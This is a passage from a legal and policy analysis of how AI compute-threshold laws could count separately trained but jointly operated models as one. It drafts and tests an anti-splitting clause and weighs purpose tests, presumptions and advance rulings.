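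This left the iPad system below the user thresholds, but the Commission could still designate it if a market investigation found that it was an important gateway. The Commission opened that investigation on the day of the main decision, as LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) recounts. It designated the iPad system in April 2024, so Apple's successful argument about separate services delayed the designation by less than eight months.

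### Whether the Commission needed Article 13

Apple challenged the App Store decision in court, but not the finding about Safari. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 8 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital services* (2026). The General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) explains that all five stores met the Act's definition of an app store, which doesn't depend on the device, and that people used them for the same purpose. Those two findings were enough to make the stores one service.

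So the Commission didn't need Article 13. It cited the article as legal background but based its conclusion on the definition and the common purpose. The General Court mentioned Article 13 only as an extra reason why the Commission could consider all the relevant evidence, including Apple's contracts and marketing.

The Commission would probably have lost if it had relied on the article's ban. Apple had opened all five stores by 2019, three years before the EU adopted the thresholds, so it could hardly have separated them to get around the Act. The Commission also didn't have to add the stores' users together to reach the thresholds, because the iPhone store met them on its own. The dispute was whether Apple's duties extended to the other four stores.

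Article 13 would matter more if a company made its services truly different to escape the threshold. The clothing and electronics apps might have different sellers, designs and customers, and a court might accept that people use them for different purposes. The apps would then count as separate services under the definition, and the Commission would have to prove why the company divided them.

For AI, the choice of definition could decide most cases before anyone asks about purpose. SB 53 identifies a model by its training, much as the Digital Markets Act identifies an operating system by what it controls. Under that technical approach, five models would be counted separately. A definition based on what customers use would be closer to the Commission's view of the App Store. A product that answers every request through one chat window might then count only once, however many models it contains.

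But the annex's test of common purpose would work badly if a drafter applied it to the models themselves. Under the annex, services with different purposes stay separate even when a company offers them as an integrated package. A planning model, a programming model and a biology model would therefore stay separate, while three nearly identical chat models would count as one. A safety law should do nearly the opposite, because specialists are more likely than near-copies to do something together that none of them could do alone.

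## Drafting the test for which models count as one

The Digital Markets Act's test of common purpose doesn't suit AI models, so a drafter needs a new one. It has to specify what to count, what links the models, how far back to look, how to add them up, and who has duties when the total is above the threshold.

SB 53 already sets some standards for such a test. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can check. A test for splitting can't fully meet all three aims, because the clearest evidence that models work together often appears only after release.

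### What to count

A drafter could count any of four things:

- a training run: "one continuous period of training";
- a model: "a foundation model, including all later training of it";
- a system: "all models that one product uses";
- a company: "all models that a developer and its affiliates train in any twelve months".

The training run is the easiest unit to measure but also the easiest to split, since a developer can stop a run and call the rest a new one.

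Current laws count models, but it isn't always clear where one model ends and another begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that distillation and merging blur the boundary. Read literally, their rule on later development by the same provider might already count three specialist models as one if that provider trained them all from the same base. But the guidelines give no example of a model that branches into several, so a developer can't be sure.

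A system is closer than a trained model to what a safety law is meant to address. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly depends on what happens after training, including the software that connects a model to tools and memory, while current thresholds measure only the trained model. But a system changes whenever someone connects another model to it, and a developer can't know before training what systems its customers will build.

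Counting a whole company's compute is the simplest option, but it is too broad if the duties include outside testing.

The best compromise is probably to keep the model as the basic unit and add a rule that treats certain groups of models as one. The law's existing duties can then apply to a group with little rewriting.

The group shouldn't be limited to foundation models, though. SB 53 defines these as models designed for generality, and the Commission likewise excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the weather. With that limit, a developer could keep a chemistry model out of the total by making it good only at chemistry. It should be enough for one model in the group to be a foundation model.

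### What links the models

| Link | Sample wording | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Common control | "models that a developer and its affiliates trained" | Combines a customer-service model with an unrelated protein model |
| Shared ancestor | "models that derive from the same trained weights" | Combines regional versions of one model, and misses specialists with separate bases |
| Joint training | "models trained to work together or on one another's outputs" | Combines successive generations, if older models write training data for newer ones |
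| Joint operation | "models that work together on users' tasks" | Combines models from developers who have never met |

Common control is the easiest link to check, provided the law defines control. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) defines it as holding 25% of the voting interests, the right to appoint most of the board, or any other "controlling influence". An investor with 30% of a lab's votes would therefore control it, although that stake alone wouldn't count as control under the EU's merger rule. Ball's definition is better for catching evasion, but "controlling influence" leaves a lot for courts to decide.

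A shared ancestor is good evidence that models are related, but not that they can do more together than separately. A developer might make twenty versions of one model for twenty languages, and nobody would gain a dangerous capability by having all of them. It would also be unreasonable to count all the descendants of a published model as one model. Pistillo and Villalobos found that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024.

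Joint training shows more about the developer's plans. If a developer trains a planner to delegate chemistry questions to a particular chemistry model, it expects to use them together. But a law that counted models as one only if they were trained together would miss models that a developer trained separately and connected later.

A test based on joint operation most closely fits the reason for adding models together, because it depends on whether the models combine their abilities. By itself the test is too broad, since any business can connect models from several suppliers.

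The test works best if it requires both joint operation and common control. The control requirement identifies someone who knows how all the models were trained, and the joint operation requirement excludes unrelated models, such as a protein model. Under this test, shared ancestry matters only when adding up the compute, and joint training is evidence that the developer meant the models to operate together.

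### How far back to look

If two models work together today, it might seem irrelevant when their developer trained them. But training methods improve, so an old model adds less capability than its compute suggests. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a two-year-old model that took 3 × 10^25 operations is about as capable as a new one that takes

3 × 10^25 / 6^2 ≈ 8 × 10^23

A clause should cover the most recent 24 months, rather than two calendar years, which is the same length of time as in the EU's merger rule. It loses little by ignoring older models, and 24 months is long enough to discourage developers from waiting it out.

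It is less obvious what should happen when a developer updates an old model. If every update restarted the period, developers would have a reason to stop fixing safety problems in old models. A minimum amount of recent training solves this:

> "models that the developer used at least 10^24 operations to train in the past 24 months"

The minimum also keeps small companies outside the rule. At 2024 prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, far more than a typical business spends on training a billing or translation model. A developer that used only models below the minimum would need more than 100 of them to reach 10^26 operations, and each would be about 31 months behind a single model trained with all the compute. For a law with the EU's threshold, the equivalent minimum would be 10^23 operations, which the European Commission already uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

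An old base model should still count toward the total if the developer has recently trained specialist models from it, because its training still contributes to their capabilities.

### Adding without double counting

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations. It then makes three specialist models from the base, for planning, programming and biology, using another 2 × 10^25 operations for each, and sells them as one product. Including the base, each specialist took 8 × 10^25 operations, so none is above 10^26.

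The correct total counts the shared base once and then adds the extra training of each model:

group compute = shared base + sum of each model's own addition

6 × 10^25 + 3 × (2 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26

Adding the three models' totals would instead give

3 × (8 × 10^25) = 2.4 × 10^26

This is twice the correct total, and the error grows with the number of models. With ten specialists, the correct total would be 2.6 × 10^26 and the naive total 8 × 10^26.

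A family of models can have more than one branching point. Suppose the developer spends 2 × 10^25 turning the base into a programming model, and then 10^25 on each of two versions of it, one for websites and one for security. The two final versions contain four separate stages of training:

6 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 + 10^25 + 10^25 = 10^26

This is exactly 10^26, so it isn't above the threshold. Naive addition would give 1.8 × 10^26, because each version took 9 × 10^25. A clause that covers both examples could define the total as

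> "the operations in every training stage that contributed to any model in the group, counting each stage once"

The developer then needs a record of each stage, which isn't hard to keep. The Commission's guidelines allow a calculation from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, gives figures on this basis for separate stages of training. The figures include the 32 chips that ran a second model to score answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. Some figures for the largest model are estimates based on measurements from a smaller one, but they are detailed enough to add up the stages without counting any twice.

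The law must also define what a stage covers, because most estimates include only the final pre-training run, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. For the three specialists, that would give 6 × 10^25, half the total. Even with a standard, estimates near the threshold remain uncertain. With the EU's 30% margin, the same developer could report a group total of 9.3 × 10^25 in good faith.

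Distillation poses a harder problem. The developer could train the 6 × 10^25 model only as a teacher, then train three new students on its outputs with 2 × 10^25 operations each. The students would share no weights with the teacher. If the law ignored the teacher's training, the counted total would fall from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 6 × 10^25, plus the operations used to produce the outputs.

The EU has this gap because it counts the compute used to produce private training data, including answers the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher. An anti-splitting clause should also count the training compute of the developer's own teacher once, as if the teacher were a shared base, but only if the students learned "in substantial part" from it. The FRONTIER Act uses that phrase for a similar purpose. Without this condition, all of the previous generation's compute would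 count toward a new generation that used just a few documents the previous one had written.

Ten small models usually can't do as much as one large model with the same total compute, but nobody has measured a discount for this that works across different groups of models. It would be better to count all the compute and let the developer show that a particular group is less capable than the total suggests.

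### The Pistillo and Villalobos adjustments

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a different way to deal with models more capable than their compute suggests. They would ignore small amounts of fine-tuning and lower the threshold for developers who use certain techniques to save compute.

| Technique | Proposed rule | In place of 10^26 | In place of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it only above 15% of the original compute | No change | No change |
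| Distillation and similar reuse of a model | Lower the threshold about tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Expansion of a smaller model | Lower the threshold to reflect savings of 20% to 76% | 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |

The 15% line is meant to separate ordinary adaptation from retraining in disguise. They derive it from the scaling results of Hoffmann and colleagues. Measurements of loss in those results vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for an improvement of 2%, which is unlikely to be chance. The extra compute needed is

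0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This calculation appears to be wrong, because it treats all of a model's loss as avoidable. In the scaling formula, extra compute reduces only the avoidable part. If that part is a fifth of the total, a 2% fall in total loss requires a 10% fall in avoidable loss, and the developer needs

0.9^(−1/0.15) ≈ 2.0

times as much compute. An increase of 15% would lower total loss by only about 0.4%, which is too little to detect with measurements that vary by 1%.

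Average loss is also a poor way to judge fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often aims at one skill. Pistillo and Villalobos show that three families of fine-tuned models improved on tests with less than 10% extra compute. They also cite a method that made large improvements with 0.1% to 1% extra compute. A specialized model could therefore gain a dangerous skill without reaching the 15% threshold.

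Later work suggests that ordinary training can easily exceed the 15% threshold. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of the budget for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. As a percentage of pre-training compute, which is what the 15% rule would measure, those shares are 25% and 39%. These models are tiny, but if large ones follow the same pattern, exceeding 15% won't indicate that a model's training was unusual.

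Applying the 15% rule to groups of models would make splitting easier. Ten specialists that each add 8 × 10^24 operations to a base of 6 × 10^25 take 1.4 × 10^26 in total, but each addition is 13% of the base and wouldn't count. Pistillo and Villalobos designed the rule for Executive Order 14110, which didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 already counts all the fine-tuning a developer does to its own model, so adding the rule would weaken that law.

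The evidence that reusing a model cuts compute tenfold is mixed. Orca, a language model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In one reinforcement learning result, an agent with teachers matched an ordinary agent in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another, reuse cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better. Some of the language model evidence concerns the size of the student rather than the compute used to train it. The direct comparison of distilled and ordinary models found a 60% reduction in compute, which is a factor of only 2.5.

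Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that if a teacher already exists, or a developer wants many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. If the developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is better. This is evidence against a single tenfold adjustment. It is also a reason to watch for families of specialists that share a teacher, since distillation is most useful when one teacher has many students.

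The figures for savings from expanding a model come mostly from small models. One method saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium, both old language models. The 76% figure comes from DeiT-B, an image model, but the same method saved only 39.2% on BERT-Base. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) notes that studies of expansion often used small amounts of data, and that larger projects included little technical analysis.

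More recent results are less favourable to a large adjustment. *UpLoop* (2026) cites a 2025 method that grew a model to its full depth with about 77% of the usual compute. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that the advantage shrinks as the original model gets larger or trains for longer. By its extrapolation, doubling a 100-billion-parameter model by stacking copies of its layers stops being worthwhile after about 13 trillion tokens of further training. That is roughly 10^25 operations, so expansion may save no compute at the American threshold. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) cites a rough rule that a trained model should be converted into a mixture of experts, in which only some parts work on each token, only if the new training budget is less than twice the original one.

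A fixed adjustment could therefore treat developers unfairly. Suppose a company expands a small model using 6 × 10^25 operations in total, 20% fewer than an ordinary model of the same quality would need. SB 53 exempts the ordinary model, which takes 7.5 × 10^25 operations, but the proposed threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover the expanded one. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves warn that most of their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure compute savings.

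They also propose adding some of the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model trained with 10^24 operations would count as 10^26 if it used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer. This addresses a gap, but the compute used per answer can change from one question to the next, so a developer couldn't know before training whether the law applied.

A clause should instead count the operations a developer actually used, including those used to train any smaller model it expanded. The Commission already does this when a provider starts from existing weights. For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos's alternative is also better than a lower threshold. It would cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, much like the rule in New York's original RAISE Act, and nobody would have to estimate how much compute distillation saved.

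### Who has the duties

If one company trains and operates all the models in the group, the duties should fall on that company. If several subsidiaries share that work, the clause should let one of them act for all, so that the regulator gets one risk assessment of the combined product instead of several partial ones.

Independent companies that agree to build a group of models together need a different rule. When a consortium has a model developed, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may treat the consortium itself as the provider. An AI clause could similarly give the duties to whoever puts the models together and require the other members to supply their compute figures.

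An integrator that only buys access to other companies' models may not know how they were trained, and it can't secure weights it doesn't hold. The EU normally makes the integrator responsible for the system and leaves the developers responsible for their models. The integrator takes over a developer's duties only if the developer clearly excluded the EU market and the integrator brought the model there anyway. Giving integrators all of a developer's duties would be a mistake, but an integrator can test its finished system and may be the only company able to do so.

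Finally, a developer could build its specialists on someone else's base model. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a draft of the EU guidelines could have given the systemic-risk duties to a company that modified a model below the threshold, if the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the combined compute of the original model and the modification was above 10^25. The final guidelines give a modifier those duties only if the original model already had systemic risk.

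The draft rule would close a gap, but it would need to set a minimum contribution by the developer. Without one, a hobbyist who slightly fine-tuned a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer. Leaving the compute of unrelated companies out of an anti-splitting clause would be simpler, since a developer who uses another company's published model is not splitting its own work.

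### A first draft and four test cases

These choices produce a short clause:

> (a) Two or more models, at least one of which is a foundation model, form a group if:
>
> (1) a developer and its affiliates used at least 10^24 operations to train each of them in the past 24 months; and
>
> (2) the developer or an affiliate offers them as part of the same product or service.
>
> (b) A group's training compute is the number of operations in every training stage that contributed to any of its models, counting each stage once.
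>
> (c) If that number is greater than 10^26, the developer has the duties of a frontier developer for the group.

The clause rightly covers the three specialists, which are the easiest case. One developer trained them and sells them as one product, so they form a group whose operations total 1.2 × 10^26.

In the second case, a developer releases a new model every five months for the same chat product. It trains five generations from scratch, using 3 × 10^25 operations for each, and keeps the old ones available because some customers have built software around them. The developer trained all five within 24 months and offers them in the same product, so the clause treats them as a group with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. This is wrong, because nobody uses two generations together and so no customer gets more than one model's abilities. A twelve-month period would reduce the total to 9 × 10^25, but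 a developer that really was splitting its models would then have to wait only half as long to avoid having them grouped. The mistake is in the words "same product or service", which describe how the company sells its models rather than how they work.

The third developer plans six models of 3 × 10^25 operations each that will work together. Before training starts, it moves three of them to a new company. It pays 80% of that company's costs but has only 20% of the votes and can't appoint the board. The two companies aren't affiliates on an ordinary reading of control, so each has a group totaling 9 × 10^25 operations and the clause covers neither. If the developer had moved the models after training, the clause would still have covered it, because the clause depends on who trained the models.

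In the fourth case, an integrator builds a research assistant from ten models, each trained by a different, unrelated developer with 2 × 10^25 operations. The total is 2 × 10^26 operations, but the integrator trained nothing and each developer trained only one model. The clause rightly gives the developers no duties, because none of them chose the combination or could have prevented it. But it also leaves nobody responsible for checking what the ten models can do together.

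### The revised clause

The second draft replaces "same product" with a definition of joint operation, extends the clause to partners that aren't affiliates, and adds a separate duty for large integrators:

> (a) Two or more models, at least one of which is a foundation model, form a group if:
>
> (1) a developer and its partners used at least 10^24 operations to train each of them in the past 24 months; and
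>
> (2) the developer or a partner operates them jointly, or supplies them for joint operation.
>
> (b) Models operate jointly if software divides a task among them, passes one model's output to another for further work, or sends different kinds of task to different models. Models do not operate jointly merely because one replaces another or because users can choose between them.
>
> (c) A developer's partners are its affiliates and any other person that:
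>
> (1) trains a model mostly with the developer's money, chips or unpublished weights; or
>
> (2) agreed with the developer, before training ended, that their models would operate jointly.
>
> (d) A group's training compute is the number of operations that the developer and its partners used in every training stage that contributed to any model in the group, counting each stage once. This includes training a teacher model if a model in the group learned in substantial part from its outputs.
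>
> (e) If that number exceeds 10^26, the developer has the duties of a frontier developer for the group as if it were one model. If several developers have duties for the same group, one may perform them for all.
>
> (f) Paragraph (e) does not apply if the developer shows that the group poses no materially greater catastrophic risk than its most capable model does alone.
>
> (g) A person with annual gross revenues above $500 million that jointly operates models from developers who are not its partners must assess the combined system for catastrophic risk. This applies only if the person knows, or could reasonably find out, that training the models took more than 10^26 operations in total.

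| Case | Total | First draft | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists with a shared base | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Five generations, never used together | 1.5 × 10^26 | Wrongly covered | Not covered |
| Six models, half of them in a company the developer funds | 1.8 × 10^26 | Missed | Covered, and the funder has duties |
| Integrator with ten unrelated developers' models | 2 × 10^26 | Missed | A large integrator must assess the system, and the developers have no duties |

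The result for the five generations holds only if the developer trained each one from scratch. If each generation continued the training of the last, the fifth model's cumulative training compute would be 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would cover it without a new clause.

The funding test is a new threshold, so companies will have a reason to stay just below it. A developer could pay 45% of the other company's costs instead of 80%. The second part of paragraph (c) would still cover the arrangement if the two companies had agreed to make their models work together. If they had no such agreement, the law should probably treat their models as separate.

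Paragraph (c) could also apply to a cloud company that pays for most of a lab's training and combines the lab's models with its own. Expecting the company to check the result isn't unfair, even if it doesn't control the lab, because it paid for both sets of models and chose to operate them together. An investor that never combines the models would have no duties under the clause.

Paragraph (f) matters most for products that choose among a small, a medium and a large model to save money. If the three models took 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the group's total would be 1.1 × 10^26, even though the product may be no more capable than the large model alone. The developer could test the whole product against the large model, with the same computing budget for each task, and show that the extra models add nothing dangerous.

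The Commission's rules for contesting a model's systemic-risk status would suit this exemption. Under those rules, the provider has to produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider also can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. This last rule is important for groups too, because a developer could otherwise escape the duty to manage a risk by promising to manage it.

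SB 53's wording on intended compute should also cover groups of models, so that a developer with a written plan for five connected models can't put off complying until it has trained the last one. A developer that connects its models only after release would need some time to comply. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would give a company at least 90 days to publish its safety framework after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The same period seems reasonable here.

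The vaguest words in the clause are "mostly", "in substantial part" and "materially". A regulator could make their application more predictable by publishing worked examples like the four above. The phrase "supplies them for joint operation" especially needs examples. It should cover a developer that sells five models separately with instructions for connecting them, but not one whose customers work out how to connect them on their own.

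## Deciding whether intent must be proved

The revised clause groups models by how they work together, regardless of why the developer trained them separately. A company with ordinary reasons for using several models may think that unfair, and a legislature may want to limit the clause to developers who split models to stay under the threshold. The law would then need a test of the developer's purpose, and somebody would have to prove it.

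### Four versions of the rule

Each version uses the revised clause's definition of a group: models that a developer and its partners trained recently and operate jointly.

1. An automatic rule: "A group whose training compute exceeds 10^26 operations counts as one model."
2. A purpose test: "Such a group counts as one model if avoiding a duty under this Act was a main purpose of training its members separately."
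3. A presumption: "A court shall presume that the developer of such a group trained its members separately to avoid this Act. The group counts as one model unless the developer proves that it would have trained them separately anyway."
4. An automatic rule with an offence: the first wording, plus "A developer commits an offence if, for the purpose of evading its duties for a group, it divides models or conceals how it trained or operates them, and fails to perform those duties."

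| Version | What the regulator must prove | What the developer can prove in reply | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Compute, who trained the models, and joint operation | The group is no more dangerous than its most capable model | Covers a harmless product |
| Purpose test | The same facts, plus a main purpose of avoidance | Other reasons explain the design | Misses careful avoiders and dangerous groups that nobody split on purpose |
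| Presumption | The same facts as for the automatic rule | It would have trained the models separately anyway | Covers an honest developer with poor records |
| Automatic rule with an offence | The automatic rule's facts for the duties, and purpose for the offence | The group is no more dangerous, or it had no purpose of evasion | Covers a harmless product, but rarely convicts its developer |

Purpose tests have the most precedents, including Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act. The vetoed *SB 1047* contained a demanding one. Its clause on corporate formalities would have applied only if affiliated companies had avoided liability "purposely and unreasonably". Even if the court was sure that a company meant to avoid liability, the company could still have defended itself by showing that it had a respectable business reason and so had not acted unreasonably.

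Presuming intent is easier for the regulator than proving it. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the EU's threshold already works as a presumption of high-impact capabilities. That presumption rests on compute, which is fairly good evidence of capability, but joint operation is poor evidence that a company split a model to avoid the threshold. Splitting a model costs a lot and complying with current duties costs little, so most groups of jointly operated models above the threshold probably exist for other reasons. If twenty companies had such groups and only one had split its models to avoid the threshold, the presumption would initially be wrong about the other nineteen.

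A pending U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, also takes the automatic approach. It defines a frontier model to include a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models". The definition has no compute threshold or purpose test. It covers a system that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety.

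### An invented evidence file

Suppose a developer has trained three models in the past two years with 9.5 × 10^25 operations each, or 2.85 × 10^26 in total. It has filed no reports. An investigator finds:

- training records in which all three runs end at 95% of the threshold;
- an email from an engineer to the head of training, who approved the plan: "At this size we also stay under 10^26 on all three";
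- a cost study, written a month before the email, which found that small models would be 42% cheaper to run than one large model;
- router logs in which every request goes to all three models, and software combines their answers.

The cost study assumed that the router would choose one model for each request. A model with a third of the compute has about 58% of the parameters (√(1/3) ≈ 0.58), so running one of the three costs 42% less than running the large model. But running all three costs about 73% more (3 × √(1/3) ≈ 1.73). The study therefore supports splitting the model only if the product runs one model per request.

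Under the automatic rule, the training records and router logs are enough to decide the case, and the email and the cost study are irrelevant. The developer could still try to show that the three models together are no more dangerous than the best of them. That would be harder to argue if the developer tells customers that combining the models' answers gives much better results.

The purpose test makes the same case hard. The email shows that an engineer had noticed the threshold, but the word "also" suggests that staying below it was a side benefit. The regulator's best evidence is the mismatch between the cost study and the router. The developer might answer that later tests showed better results when all three models worked on every request, and that customers would pay for the improvement. The developer would probably win if it has records of those tests from before the training runs.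 Without them, courts could reasonably disagree about whether avoidance was a main purpose.

A purpose test also gives developers' lawyers a reason to tell engineers not to mention the threshold in emails. The regulator would then lose evidence from the companies most worried about an investigation, while careless but innocent companies would still mention the threshold.

Under the presumption, the mismatch counts against the developer because it has to explain why it trained three models and then ran all of them for every request. Without the later tests, it would probably lose. If the logs showed one model answering each request, the cost study would match the product and the developer would probably win, even with the same email and training records.

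Under the automatic rule with an offence, the developer would have a frontier developer's duties for the three models together, but a criminal court would probably not convict it on this evidence. That seems the best of the four results, because the public gets an assessment of the combined product and nobody is imprisoned on evidence that depends on the word "also".

### Ordinary reasons for using several models

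Many companies combine models for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and found that 59% of the 86 systems it analysed, all in use or on trial, used more than one model. Half of the 20 teams interviewed for the study also combined models.

Cost was one reason teams used more than one model. A team whose agent helped engineers deal with software failures sent simple tasks to small models and harder ones to a powerful model. Voice products needed a speech model as well as a language model, and some teams paired a chemistry model with a general reasoning model. Teams also kept an old model running beside the new one because they had built their software around the old model's behaviour, and upgrading could break it.

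Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed an immediate answer. Some companies chose openly available models for privacy, because they couldn't legally send sensitive data to an outside provider. A hospital, for example, might use a small model on its own computers for patient records and an outside model for everything else.

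These figures don't show how many developers train several models to work together. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly from the leading labs, and 70% of the surveyed systems used existing models without changing their weights. So most of these companies are integrators, and the revised clause wouldn't group the models they license. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

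Engineers also divide work among agents to make it more reliable. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) recommends giving each agent only one tool, because an agent with several tools may choose the wrong one or use it incorrectly. Its example replaces an agent that could both collect and publish text with two agents that each do one job. Both agents could run on the same model, so reliability explains why a product has several agents but not why its developer trained several models.

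An investigator can check whether a developer's stated reason fits the product:

| Stated reason | What the records should show | Does the invented file fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap models answer many requests alone | No, all three answer every request |
| Speed | The product responds faster than one large model would | Perhaps, if the three run at the same time |
| Specialisation | The models had different training data and excel at different tasks | Unknown until someone tests them |
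| Privacy | One model handles sensitive data separately | No, all three receive every request |

### When the developer had more than one reason

The hypothetical developer may have wanted both a better product and fewer duties. Courts face the same problem in employment cases. Belton's *Mixed-motive Cases in Employment Discrimination Law Revisited* distinguishes cases where an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason from pretext cases, where only one of the two reasons was real. A regulator could call the cost study a pretext if someone had written it afterwards to justify the design. But the study came before the email, so the developer probably had mixed motives.

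Verstein, in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, identifies four common legal standards for such cases. They give different results for the developer:

- Any motive: was avoidance one of its reasons? Probably, if the head of training cared about the point in the email.
- Primary motive: was avoidance its most important reason? The file doesn't show this.
- Sole motive: was avoidance its only reason? Almost certainly not.
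- But-for motive: would it have acted differently if avoidance hadn't been a reason? This depends on what else it would have built.

The sole-motive standard would make the law nearly useless, because a developer can almost always find some saving. The any-motive standard would be too broad, because it would catch companies for discussing their legal duties, which any competent company will do before spending $200 million on training.

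*The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (Verstein, 2018) reports that courts increasingly use the but-for standard. That standard is better, but a drafter has to specify which decision it applies to. Suppose a developer would have trained three models in any case, but reduced each from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.5 × 10^25 to stay below SB 53's threshold. Avoiding the law changed the models' size but not their number. Training a smaller model is lawful even if the only reason is to avoid SB 53, so the test should be whether the developer would have divided the work without the law. Training runs that end at 95% of the threshold are good evidence that the developer chose the models' size to avoid the law, but weak evidence that it divided the work for that reason.

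The standard also excuses a developer that had two reasons to split a model, each sufficient on its own. If the cost savings alone would have persuaded it to train three models, its wish to avoid the threshold didn't change the decision. That is a reasonable ground for not punishing the company but a poor reason to leave the models untested.

US employment law partly separates these questions. A worker can win a discrimination case by proving prejudice was one motive for a decision, but the employer avoids paying damages if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway. An AI law could similarly impose its duties regardless of the developer's motive, but reduce the penalty if the developer would have trained the models separately even without the law.

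The law should also specify whose motive counts, because hundreds of people may work on a training run and some will have opinions about regulation. The relevant people are those who approved the decision to train several models. An engineer's email matters only if it influenced them or reported what they thought.

### Fair notice

A developer needs to know before training whether the law will count its models together. LawAI, a legal research group, told California's working group on frontier models that a threshold should set a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar". Under a purpose test, whether the models count together depends on how a court later reads the company's emails. The test gives some protection to developers who have never thought about the law, but few companies training models with close to 10^26 operations are in that position.

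An automatic rule can also be unclear. Warner's bill covers a system that "could be modified" to become dangerous, and a provider may not know whether its system fits that description until someone tries to modify it. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 had a similar problem. Pistillo and Villalobos note that it covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final version dropped that test.

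Specific exemptions would reduce the uncertainty. A regulator could exempt models that only convert speech to text or text to speech, since adding one to a chatbot is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. It should also exempt models that only screen requests or answers for danger. Otherwise, a developer just below the threshold could take on new duties by adding a safety filter. Both exemptions should depend on what the model can do, because a developer could call a general model a filter and then use it for other work.

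For harder cases, the law could offer advance rulings. A developer would describe its planned models, their training compute and how they will work together, and the regulator would have, say, 60 days to answer. The ruling would bind the regulator as long as the description stayed accurate. If the developer in the invented file got a ruling for a router that picks one model per request and later ran all three models together, it could no longer rely on the ruling.

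Advance rulings work much better with an automatic rule than with a purpose test. A regulator can decide from a technical plan whether models will operate jointly, but it can't easily judge a company's motives from an application that its lawyers wrote. Asking for a ruling would itself show that the company had the threshold in mind. Developers may use rulings to find the exact edge of the law, which is tolerable if the legislature is content to exempt products beyond that edge. The regulator can publish anonymous summaries of its rulings so that small companies get the same information as large ones.

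Warner's bill would give developers less protection than this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have to create a procedure for contesting whether a model must be registered, but the bill doesn't require it to answer before training starts. A provider would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill doesn't define "provider", so it's unclear who would have to hand over the weights when an integrator rents access to other companies' models and can't do so itself.

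Before suing a provider that missed that deadline, the Attorney General would have to allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the agency access. A company that runs its models on its own servers could do this in a week, but one that had published the weights couldn't withdraw them at all.

New rules should normally apply only to the future. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires at least 180 days' notice before a change to its thresholds takes effect, and the change applies only to duties that arise afterwards. A new splitting clause could work the same way, but it should still count compute used before it took effect, because developers would otherwise rush to finish training before the deadline. A developer whose existing models formed a group would have 180 days to comply and would face no penalty for the time before that.

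A developer that deliberately hid a group after the clause took effect shouldn't get this fresh start. It should owe every report it missed.

### Proof for the duties and proof for penalties

A regulator should need different proof to count models together than to fine their developer. Counting the models together means that somebody assesses the combined product, so if the regulator is wrong, the developer pays for an unnecessary assessment and perhaps loses some time. A regulator that fines the developer for deliberate avoidance also accuses it of acting in bad faith.

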